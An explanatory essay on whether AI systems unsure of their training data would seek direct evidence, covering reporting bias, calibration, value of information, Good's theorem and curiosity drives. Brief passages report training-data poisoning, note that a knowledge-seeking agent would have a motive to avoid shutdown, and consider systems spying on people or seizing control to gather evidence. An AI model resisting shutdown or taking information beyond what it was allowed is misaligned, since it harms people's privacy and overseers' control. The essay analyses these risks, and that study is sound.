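# Whether AI systems unsure of their training data would seek direct evidence of the world

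## What a model trained on human records does not know

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their information from training data. This data consists of text, images and other records that people produced and developers collected, much of it from the public web. The records stop at some date, omit much of the world and contain mistakes. A system could try to fill these gaps by gathering direct evidence, meaning information it gets by observing, measuring, experimenting or asking instead of recalling it from training. Whether AI systems would do this, and whether people should want them to, depends first on what the gaps are and whether anything in the system detects them.

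### How a model comes by its beliefs

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Developers run an enormous body of writing through it and adjust its internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the word that comes next. To reliably complete "The capital of France is", the model has to store something that works like knowledge. Here, "belief" means a stable tendency to produce one answer over others. Nothing in the procedure checks the model's answers against the world. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that training rewards plausible continuations rather than true ones, and that when the model lacks the answer, the most plausible continuation is still fluent and confident-looking.

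Developers then train the predictor further to make it an assistant. Some of this training is imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce what people did or wrote, such as sample answers to questions. Some is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outcomes of the system's actions, often according to how much people like them. People sometimes like false answers, so this later training can introduce new errors.

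The two phases of training can leave a model with two different beliefs about the same thing. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested for the current year in two ways. One test gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and found the year at which the predicted verb switched from the past tense to the present or future. The other asked models what year it was. The choice of tense came from the original prediction training, while the answer to the direct question came from the later training. When the model's instructions stated a different year, the answer changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the tense did so in only 1.7%. Telling a model the date may therefore change little besides its reply about the date.

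A model that only answers replies to questions, while an agent chooses actions over several steps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) adopts a definition in which an agent observes its surroundings, keeps track of the current state, decides, acts, and adjusts to the result. The same language model can do either. Connected to a search engine, a code interpreter or a camera, it becomes the part of an agent that makes decisions, and it can check things for itself. Without tools, it can only ask its user.

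### What the records lack and what they get wrong

The simplest gap is the period after a model's cutoff date, from which its training data contain little or nothing. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model answered from older, laxer American workplace standards. In February 2024 the European Union approved rules that lower its own limit to that level after a transition period. The reply gave no indication that it might be out of date.

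A model's declared training cutoff can differ from the date its knowledge ends. Pęzik and colleagues asked a large set of models 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the point at which accuracy dropped. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy dropped in September 2023. OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. Such mismatches arise partly because the contents of web archives do not match the archives' dates, as *Dated Data* (2024) found. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past the stated cutoff.

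A less visible gap comes from what people do not bother to write. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked up word counts in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". A reader who knew the world only through these counts would think killing more common than breathing. This is called reporting bias, and more text does not fix it, because the people writing it have the same habits. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found this in image captions. They estimate that in LAION, a large collection of captioned web pictures, only about 0.1% of captions actually describe where one object is relative to another. Larger models and data sets did not overcome the weakness, but asking annotators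 to write down what they would normally leave out helped.

An everyday example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Model Says Walk* that such questions are harder to interpret than they seem. They tested ten models on pairs of questions that differed by one small edit, which removed an unstated requirement such as having the car there. Claude Opus 4.6 took the requirement into account every time it applied, but also acted on it in 18% of trials where it did not. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two cases apart as well as the human raters did. Li and colleagues measured behaviour and did not trace it to the training data, so reporting bias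 is only a plausible cause.

Human records cover some places and languages far more than others. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models on regional vocabulary, and they generally did best on Spain's, although Mexico has far more speakers. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of training sets in which South American material averaged less than 0.2%. Asking in the local language does not solve the problem, since *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that Western languages gave the best results even for questions about non-Western countries. But some models did better on questions about India, China and Japan than on those about Germany or Spain.

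Human records also contain false information that a model can learn and repeat. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in published papers, though no such technique exists. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports one investigator's guess that software misread a two-column article from 1959 in which "vegetative" sat directly across from "electron microscopy". A team at QUT, an Australian university, later found that GPT-3 reproduced the phrase and that older models did not. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, the team thinks the likely source is Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that many AI companies use. Chatbots have also repeated deliberate inventions. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* recounts how they treated "bixonimania", a skin disease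 that a Sweden-based team had made up as a test, as real.

A growing share of the record is no longer human. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages and corrected for the mistakes of AI-text detectors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. That share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in the two years to January 2025. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the web's most central sites. Even when this text is true, it makes the record's sources less independent. This problem is separate from model collapse, the decline that some researchers expect when models train on one another's output. Fifty pages that all derive from one model's answer should count as one source, but a system that learns from them has little information about their shared origin.

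Some people also write text specifically to get it into training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit of Common Crawl that found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. A widely used open model reproduced some of that material nearly word for word. This shows that the text got into the model's training data, but not how often an ordinary question would bring it out. An attacker may not need much text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compromised models of every size they tested with about 250 documents.

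### Ignorance without uncertainty

Training data can be incomplete, as when they lack the new European lead limit, or unreliable, as when they contain a microscopy technique that does not exist. Neither defect makes a system unsure unless the system represents it as uncertainty, so that it behaves differently where its information is thin or doubtful. Llama's answer about lead lacked relevant information, but nothing in its wording suggested uncertainty.

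*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice when a question lacks information they need to answer it. The researchers took 142 factual questions and made a second version of each with the subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest anyway, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Wrong answers were hedged slightly more often on the incomplete questions than on the complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may differ with more reasoning. A missing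 subject is also not quite the same as a gap in training data, though it should be easier to notice because it is visible in the question.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training leads models to guess when unsure because of how tests are scored. Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally informed model that abstains, and developers tune their models to do well on tests.

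The match between how sure a system is and how often it is right is called calibration, and strong models can be badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its average stated chance of success was 0.617, but the observed success rate was 0.103. Picking problems this way favours those that the model overrates, so the gap is weaker evidence about its confidence on ordinary questions, where results are more mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overconfidence on average but underconfidence on the easiest tasks. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two of the 15 models scored better than the human tester, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

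Training can also teach a model to decline questions about events after its data end. In the news-event test, Pęzik and colleagues invited every model to write "I don't know". Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% when the events came after its training cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B's rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%, so it still answered most of the questions about later events.

None of these measurements directly shows what a model represents internally. A model's stated confidence is also generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training how people talk when they feel sure, which gives it no information about how often such talk is correct. A system may have an internal signal of doubt that its wording doesn't reflect, or it may hedge without having any such signal.

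### Where direct evidence begins

A web search can correct a model's outdated knowledge. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without an internet connection. Its training data ended in 2024, and its replies insisted that the year was still 2024 and accused him of trickery. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model corrected itself once it had live information.

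But a search returns more human text, with most of the defects already described. Newer text can correct the outdated lead limit, but it is no more likely to mention that people breathe, and a search for "vegetative electron microscopy" will find the papers that use the phrase. A thermometer registers the temperature of a room whether or not anyone thought it worth writing down, and the reading can't have been copied from someone else's article. The instrument can still be faulty, and the model that interprets the reading still learned from the old records. Running a piece of code to see whether it works also provides direct evidence.

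A person's answer falls between written records and direct evidence. It is testimony, so it can be mistaken or deceitful, like anything on the web. But the person can go and check when asked, and can supply a fact that no document contains, such as whether the car is already at the car wash. A system may also disbelieve a person who is right, as Gemini did in its replies to Karpathy.

### Four places where the claim can fail

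Four claims make up the idea that AI systems unsure of their training data would seek evidence, with consequences for people. Any of them can be false while the others are true.

First, the system has to register its uncertainty. Llama, with its outdated standard and its untroubled wording, gave no sign of doing so.

Second, the evidence has to be worth having. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding with a piece of evidence than without it. If a worker's blood lead is several times higher than any limit ever in force, looking up the newest limit would not change the decision. Waiting can also matter, because keeping a choice open until more is known has its own value, called option value.

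Third, the system has to act. It could register doubt and stand to gain from a search, yet answer without searching because its training rewarded answering. Pęzik and colleagues point out that even models with search tools may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date. Curiosity, a disposition to seek information, would move a system to look. The system may pursue information as an instrumental goal, because it helps with something else, such as giving sound medical advice, or as a final goal, for its own sake, in which case it has no obvious point at which to stop. Either form of curiosity may involve exploration, which means taking an action to learn what it does, at some sacrifice of immediate results.

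Fourth, seeking evidence has to help or harm people, and which it does depends heavily on how the system seeks it. Reading a regulation harms nobody, but opening the worker's medical file without permission might. Some expect the need for evidence to protect people, because a system that depends on the world for information would have a reason to preserve those who can supply it. Others expect it to endanger people, because it could lead a system to spy on them, experiment on them or take control of what it wants to measure.

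## Working out when evidence is worth its cost

Evidence that could not change a decision, like the newest lead limit for a worker far above all the older ones, is worth nothing. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, turns this thought into a calculation. An agent gives each outcome a number for how good it is, called its utility, and gives each possibility a probability. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by those probabilities. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the evidence, minus the expected utility of choosing without it:

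VOI = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here *e* is a possible result of looking, P(e) is its probability, and *a* is an available action. "Max" means the agent takes the best action. It picks an action separately for each result on the left of the minus sign, but must pick a single action for all results on the right.

### An order for a spare part

Suppose a purchasing system is deciding whether to order a spare part for a machine. Exactly one of two parts, A and B, fits, and the system is 80% sure that it is A. A right order earns 100, a wrong one loses 200, and not ordering earns 0. Ordering A at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. Ordering B would be worth −140, so ordering A is the best choice on present information.

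If the system could open the machine and see for certain which part fits, it would always order the right part and earn 100, so perfect evidence adds 60.

Now the system has a gauge instead of the full inspection, and the gauge picks out the right part 90% of the time. When the gauge points to A, the system's confidence in A rises to about 97% and it orders A. When the gauge points to B, its confidence in A drops to about 31%, which is low enough to make B the better order. The system therefore follows the gauge in both cases and expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, so the gauge adds 30. If the system loses more than 30 in money or delay by using the gauge, it should order at once.

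The value of evidence also depends on what the system could do differently after seeing it. If part B were not for sale, bad news about part A could only help the system avoid a loss, so both kinds of evidence would be worth less.

| Situation | Ordering at once | Perfect evidence adds | 90% gauge adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure of A, B also for sale | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| 80% sure of A, B not for sale | 40 | 40 | 28 |
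| 99% sure of A, B also for sale | 97 | 3 | 0 |

The value in the last row is exactly zero because no reading could change what the system does. If it is 99% sure of A and the gauge points to B, it is still about 92% sure of A, and A is still the best order. With these payoffs, the gauge is worth nothing once the system is more than about 95% sure. At 99%, a gauge would have to be right more than about 98% of the time to be worth anything.

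In this way, overconfidence removes the reason to look. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of information for an ideal agent that knows the true probabilities. A real system has to use its own estimates, and the formula gives the wrong answer if those are wrong. Suppose a system is 99% confident but right only 80% of the time. It expects 97 from each order but averages 40. It calculates that the gauge is worthless, though a well-calibrated system would use it and gain 30 per order. Giving it the reading for free would not help, since it would order A regardless. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's overconfidence about geometry conjectures shows that gaps of this size can occur, at least on problems that a model picks for itself.

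### Good's theorem

None of the evidence in the table has a negative value. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and adds that the evidence has strictly positive value whenever it has some chance of changing the decision.

The proof relies on the fact that an agent that looks can still do whatever it would have done without looking. So for each possible result, the best action given that result is at least as good as the action that seemed best beforehand, and looking therefore does at least as well on average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total income could choose one tax scheme for the whole country or give each state the scheme that works best there. The state-by-state policy can't do worse, because in every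 state it does at least as well as the national scheme.

The theorem is about expected value, so evidence can still mislead in a particular case. In the parts example, there is an 8% chance that A fits but the gauge points to B. The system then loses 200, when it would have earned 100 without looking. Good proved that such losses never outweigh the gains in expectation, judged by the probabilities the agent held before it looked.

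Others had the idea before Good. Skyrms found a version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces another to a 1931 article. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that makes a claim more likely without making it certain, which covers most readings from real instruments. In recent work on AI, *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for agents that retrieve parts of their own history, and *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) summarizes the result as "A Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself". (A Bayesian agent revises its probabilities by the standard rule for taking in evidence.) The latter paper adds that, as a consequence, buyers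 will want to inspect more and more if inspecting is free.

Evidence is "free" here if getting it sacrifices nothing the agent values. Opening the worker's medical file without permission takes away some of the worker's privacy, but if the system's goal gives no weight to privacy, reading the file is free and the theorem counts in favour of doing it.

### Where the theorem stops

Ahmed and Salow describe Good's result as an apparent platitude that may be false. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". The dispute is over the proof's assumptions, so neither position requires an error in the proof itself.

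The theorem's most obvious assumption is that looking costs nothing. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* points out that nobody thinks you have to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, or think for long before braking at a red light. Small costs also add up. Even when information is free, Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more of it and put off its decision. If the agent takes every piece, it never acts. Each delay looks harmless, but never acting is worse than choosing at the start. An agent that can search without limit therefore needs a rule for stopping, and it can't get one by applying the theorem one search at a time.

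Checking something can also change it. Skyrms recalls a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked if he is sure it is dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to check. Many tests of materials and components also use up the item being tested.

Other people's reactions can have the same effect. Suppose the gauge belongs to the parts supplier, who sees the system using it and raises the price by 50. A right order now earns 50 and a wrong one loses 250. The best plan after looking is to order A if the gauge points to A and otherwise order nothing, which is worth 31. Ordering at once, without looking at the gauge, would have been worth 40. More generally, *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) states that Good's guarantee requires that the agent's actions do not alter the probabilities of the states they depend on, and this condition can fail in games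 against other players.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take an open box containing $1,000. Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside the closed box. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the world, recommends refusing, because you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and people who take both usually find the closed box empty. Good's theorem still holds under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes.

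#### Agents that cannot trust their own reading

Good's proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will respond to the evidence correctly. Neth argues that no reasonable agent should be certain of that. In his example, a charming stranger at a racetrack offers an opinion about the horses. You could listen and ignore anything unhelpful, but only if you trust yourself to ignore it. If you think you might be taken in, walking away can be the best choice, even if you would in fact have judged the advice perfectly. In Skyrms's version of the Ulysses story, Ulysses has the same problem with the sirens, because he expects their song to make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous.

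This limit seems the most relevant one for language models, because some people write web pages to mislead them. A model that can't reliably discount such pages may do better by not reading some of them.

Neth also mentions Good's later result that the argument does not work when one agent decides whether another should look. The parts example shows why. Suppose the purchasing system's owner knows from past orders that the system is right 99% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Without the gauge, the system will earn 97 on average. If it is given the gauge, it will follow the gauge, be right only 90% of the time, and earn 70. The system gains 30 from looking by its own probabilities but loses 27 by the owner's. People who decide whether an AI system should gather evidence are in the owner's position, so they can't take Good's theorem as a reason to say yes.

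Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample concerns blurry observation. You glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and you can only tell the direction to within one step. If the hand is at 53, your evidence is that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you think the number is probably even, which is wrong. Wherever the hand points, you end up favoring the wrong answer in the same way. If someone offered you bets on "odd" and "even" at 60 cents each, with a winning bet paying a dollar, you would refuse both before looking and buy the losing one afterwards. The case depends on your not knowing exactly what your evidence is, and Ahmed and Salow admit that this is contested. It may also matter less for a machine that stores each sensor reading as a number, since it can check which reading it got.

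They propose replacing Good's principle with a weaker one, that an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can freely do so. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. The purchasing system, for example, could ask a technician to fit whichever part matches the machine, without finding out which part that was. A system that can get the benefit of information this way has less reason to collect it.

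#### Agents that dislike risk

The remaining limit comes from attitudes to risk. In a well-known puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, 100 lottery tickets are numbered and one is drawn. Ahmed and Salow give the prizes in millions of dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

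Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, since a million is unlikely either way and five million is better. But they prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because gamble 4 makes the million certain. No assignment of utilities can produce both preferences. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice both gambles pay the same on those tickets. Under expected utility theory's independence rule, such shared prizes should not affect the choice.

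Now someone offers to tell you, before you choose, whether the winning ticket is between 1 and 11. If it is, gambles 1 and 3 become identical, and so do gambles 2 and 4. You would then have to make the same choice in both situations, although you now want to make opposite ones. So in at least one situation, the free news could lead you to take a gamble you now reject, and you would rather not hear it. Wakker (1988) proved more generally, in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, that anyone who violates independence will sometimes turn down free information.

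Wakker thinks this counts against violating independence. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues instead that declining evidence can be rational when the gains from good evidence do not make up for the risk of misleading evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow, in *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence*, argue that if Buchak is right about risk, avoiding evidence can even be commendable for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs. But Schlee, in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, showed that perfect information never has negative value, even for agents who violate independence, as long as they satisfy a weak dominance condition. For these agents, only partial evidence can have negative value, and partial evidence is the kind that AI systems usually get. Since most people have Allais's preferences,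 a system that learned to choose by imitating people might have them too.

### Curiosity with and without a purpose

In all these calculations, information is an instrumental goal that helps the agent do something else well. Its curiosity therefore has a limit. The purchasing system stops looking when the next test would cost more than it is worth, and it never investigates anything that can't affect an order.

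An AI with curiosity as a final goal would keep seeking evidence even when it could not affect its decisions. Suppose the designers of the purchasing system gave it a bonus worth 50 for each gauge reading, however useful the reading was. It would pay up to 80 for a reading that improves its orders by 30. At 99% confidence, it would still pay up to 50 for a reading that could not change its order. Elon Musk's proposal for a maximally curious AI calls for this kind of curiosity.

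Researchers build such bonuses into AI systems because ordinary rewards are often too rare to learn from. An agent rewarded only at the exit of a large maze may wander for a very long time before it gets there. A common remedy is to reward prediction error. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe after each action, and its reward grows with the prediction's error. A new corridor is hard to predict, so exploring it brings a large reward. As the model learns the corridor, the reward fades and the agent moves on. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in 54 environments, many of them video games. Agents with no access to the score often made good progress, since doing well in a game tends to reveal new things.

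They also demonstrated the noisy TV problem. They put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, with each new picture chosen at random. No model can learn to predict a random picture, so the prediction error stayed high and the agent kept receiving reward for changing the channel. It learned to reach the maze's goal much more slowly. Its designers had rewarded surprise as a stand-in for learning, but random noise can keep surprising an agent without teaching it anything.

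*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that avoids this trap. The agent assigns a probability to each of a large set of hypotheses about how its world works. It values an observation by how far it shifts those probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities after the observation and those before. Suppose a coin might be fair or might have two heads. The first few flips shift the probabilities a lot. After a thousand flips with about as many heads as tails, the next flip is still hard to predict, but it teaches the agent nothing and so has no value. Similarly, the agent sees no value in watching a noisy television once it has worked out that the pictures are random.

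The paper proves that the agent learns its environment so well that it can predict the results of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps, meaning situations it could never escape to learn more. The same reasoning that makes it cautious would also give it a motive to avoid being switched off, since it would then learn nothing. The full version of the agent can't be run exactly because it considers every environment that a computer could simulate. It is best read as a precise description of what wanting knowledge for its own sake would involve. That description includes the people in the environment only as something to learn about.

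### Whether a capable mind needs to be curious

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book arguing against building superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a very intelligent system would not have to be curious. Some people assume it would, because a mind without curiosity would never learn enough to be effective. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an effective system has to investigate things, but they think it could do so without a drive to explore or any delight in discovery. It could estimate what a piece of information is worth and seek it whenever the estimate was high enough.

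One objection is that the value of some discoveries can't be estimated in advance. A curious person might dig at an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and find treasure, while a machine that acted only on calculated value would leave it alone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human instincts about what to investigate come from a long record of cases in which investigating proved useful. A capable system could study the same record and adopt a policy, such as always investigating strange noises in the house and investigating discoloured soil when that takes little effort. It could also revise the policy much faster than evolution revises an instinct.

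They also argue that a system that already calculates the value of evidence well would gain nothing by modifying itself to love discovery, just as a driver would gain nothing from a drug that made opening car doors delightful. The system might even do worse, by spending time on puzzles that lead nowhere. For the same reason, they think a system that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with the calculation if it could.

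Soares's earlier post, *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, separates three things that people confuse: curiosity as something to value for its own sake, curiosity as a drive that evolution produced, and the behaviour that curiosity causes, such as attending to a surprise until it makes sense. An effective AI probably needs the behaviour, but that doesn't mean it will value curiosity.

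All this shows that a mind could work without the drive, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that what training will produce is a separate question. They write that language models may get some instrumental strategies "mixed into their terminal values just like humans did", and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They expect these to differ from human curiosity.

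Commenters on Soares's post disagree about how likely this is. One expects powerful systems to have curiosity drives by default. A superintelligence could plan which investigations to make, but before a system reaches that point, a drive to explore is a very effective addition to its other rewards. Another argues that agents learn to be curious only where curiosity increases their reward. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit its mother's skills, whereas a robot can copy another robot's trained network. Systems that pool their experience and learn from the vast record of what people have already tried may need little exploration of their own.

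The calculating approach also has a weakness that *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* does not dwell on, because it is about superintelligences, which would presumably have good probabilities. A system that calculates whether to look has to rely on the same beliefs that looking would correct. The purchasing system with its mistaken 99% would calculate perfectly and never use the gauge. An agent rewarded for prediction errors is less exposed to this problem, because it can earn the reward from what it observes even if it felt sure beforehand. For systems as badly calibrated as some current models, a crude drive to check things might work better than a sophisticated calculation, though it would waste some time on unpredictable noise.

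### Whether almost any goal calls for information

If an AI system can seek information because it calculates that the information would be useful, without being curious, then systems with very different goals might all seek information. Researchers call something a convergent instrumental goal when it is useful for a wide range of final goals. Self-preservation is the standard example, and acquiring information is often included. If acquiring information is such a goal, we could predict that an AI system would look for evidence even if we didn't know its final goals.

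Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests ideas of this kind mathematically. He represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. The agent has more power at a given point when it can bring about a larger set of probability distributions over those outcomes. Tarsney imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one branch of the tree offers everything that another does and something more, this agent is more likely to choose the larger branch, because it can never do worse there and will do better for some goals.

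An agent that gets free information before acting keeps every option it had, because it can ignore what it sees, and it gains the option of acting differently depending on the result. Tarsney notes that this is closely related to Good's theorem and concludes that his results cover information as a convergent goal.

Looking never shrinks an agent's options, but it doesn't always expand them in a way that serves the agent's goals. If no possible result would change what the agent does, it is indifferent to looking, and Tarsney's agents settle such ties at random. So the safe prediction is only that an agent won't refuse free and relevant evidence. Agents may accept some cost or risk for a larger set of options, but the theorem doesn't specify how much. Agents with different goals will also want different information. The purchasing system, for example, has a reason to find out which part fits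 but not to learn about beetles.

The prediction weakens further when gathering evidence takes money or time. The agent can't use those resources for other things, so each branch of the tree contains options that the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In one of his examples, an agent facing three possible outcomes can either rule out one, leaving the other two equally likely, or raise one to a 60% chance, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that finds two outcomes excellent and one terrible will rule out the terrible one, while an agent that finds one excellent and two terrible will take the 60% chance of the excellent one. We can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent it is, and the same is true of many choices between buying an expensive test and keeping the money.

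Tarsney thinks the results are more predictive for agents with a real chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to an agent with almost any goal. They are less predictive for agents with many strong competitors, because pursuing power is then risky and closes off other options.

He also assumes that his agents maximise expected utility, and he doubts the common argument that any sufficiently optimised system must do so. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones. Developers choose the data and rewards that shape a system's goals, and training could leave a system with a strong aversion to certain actions, even ones that would help it. An aversion to reading other people's files, for example, would outweigh a small gain in information, and possibly a large one.

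## Checking whether training produces a system that looks

The purchasing system paid for a gauge reading whenever the reading was worth more than it cost, because the system was assumed to calculate expected utility. Developers do not program language models to do this. A model does what its training has made likely, so it can have a strong reason to look but no tendency to do so.

A small game makes it easier to compare the stages of training. A prize of 100 is behind one of two doors, and a player can pay 5 to find out which before opening one. Guessing wins 50 on average, while looking first always wins and nets 95, so anyone who doesn't already know where the prize is should look.

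### Copying people who already knew

Suppose developers train a system to play by imitating demonstrators who all knew where the prize was. No demonstrator paid to look, since that would have wasted 5. The recordings show people opening the left door in half the games and the right door in the other half, and always winning. The system can't see what the demonstrators knew, so it learns to open each door half the time without looking, and it averages 50.

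Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. They prove that a student who imitates as well as possible learns the teacher's average behaviour across situations the student can't tell apart. More recordings only help the student match that average more closely.

The same result applies to a mixed group of demonstrators. If one in five did not know where the prize was and paid to look, the imitator also looks in only a fifth of its games, even though it needs to look in all of them. It averages 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50 = 59.

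Weihs and colleagues also describe a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. A student who can see only a short distance should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. Instead, a student trained to imitate the teacher learns to step left or right at random until it comes within sight of an end. In a two-dimensional version of this task, students did nearly as well as possible when their teacher could see no farther than they could, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther.

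In another of their tasks, Poisoned Doors, one door has a combination lock and a prize of 1 behind it. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, hides a prize of 2, and each of the rest carries a penalty of 2. A player who doesn't know where the 2 is does best by learning the code through trial and error and taking the 1. A teacher who knows where the 2 is opens that door, and a student who copies the teacher opens unlocked doors at random. In the experiment, imitation averaged −0.59, reinforcement learning alone 0, and the usual combinations of the two −0.17. A method that imitated the teacher only where the student could reproduce the teacher's choices, and otherwise learned from reward, earned the full 1.

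That task was designed to make imitation fail. In another task, where the agent has to cross rivers of lava in a grid world, imitation scored 0.88 out of 1 and reinforcement learning alone scored 0. Developers keep using imitation partly because it is often the only practical way to get a system started.

Most of these experiments were about navigation, so applying them to language takes some judgement. But much writing comes from people who, like the demonstrators, already have the information they need. The author of an encyclopedia entry has looked up the date of a battle, and the entry gives the date without describing the search. Other records do include the search. In programming forums, people ask for the error message, run the code and report what happened. A model that imitates such threads could learn to ask and test, at least in similar conversations.

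### Taking a guess as evidence

Imitation can also remove the doubt that would have given the system a reason to look. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on the expert's games correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

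Now the model plays by itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. It then predicts what will happen next as it learned to, by treating its choice as an expert's, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model should instead treat its own action as an intervention, which means the action can have effects but carries no information about what was already in the box, so the chance of a prize stays at one half.

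The delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is an ordinary machine, so the odds that it is the best, compared with any one of the others, should fall to a third of what they were. But the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. An imitator that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies the odds by six, so they double after the loss. In two of three printed runs, the deluded imitator mostly played a wrong machine. Imitators that treated their actions as interventions tried more machines, and all three ended up mainly playing the best one.

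The paper's language example is an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that it's tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. The same mistake can happen on a larger scale if a model's text ends up on the web and developers train on it, because the training reinforces the model's existing errors. This is a practical concern because a growing share of the text on the web is written by AI.

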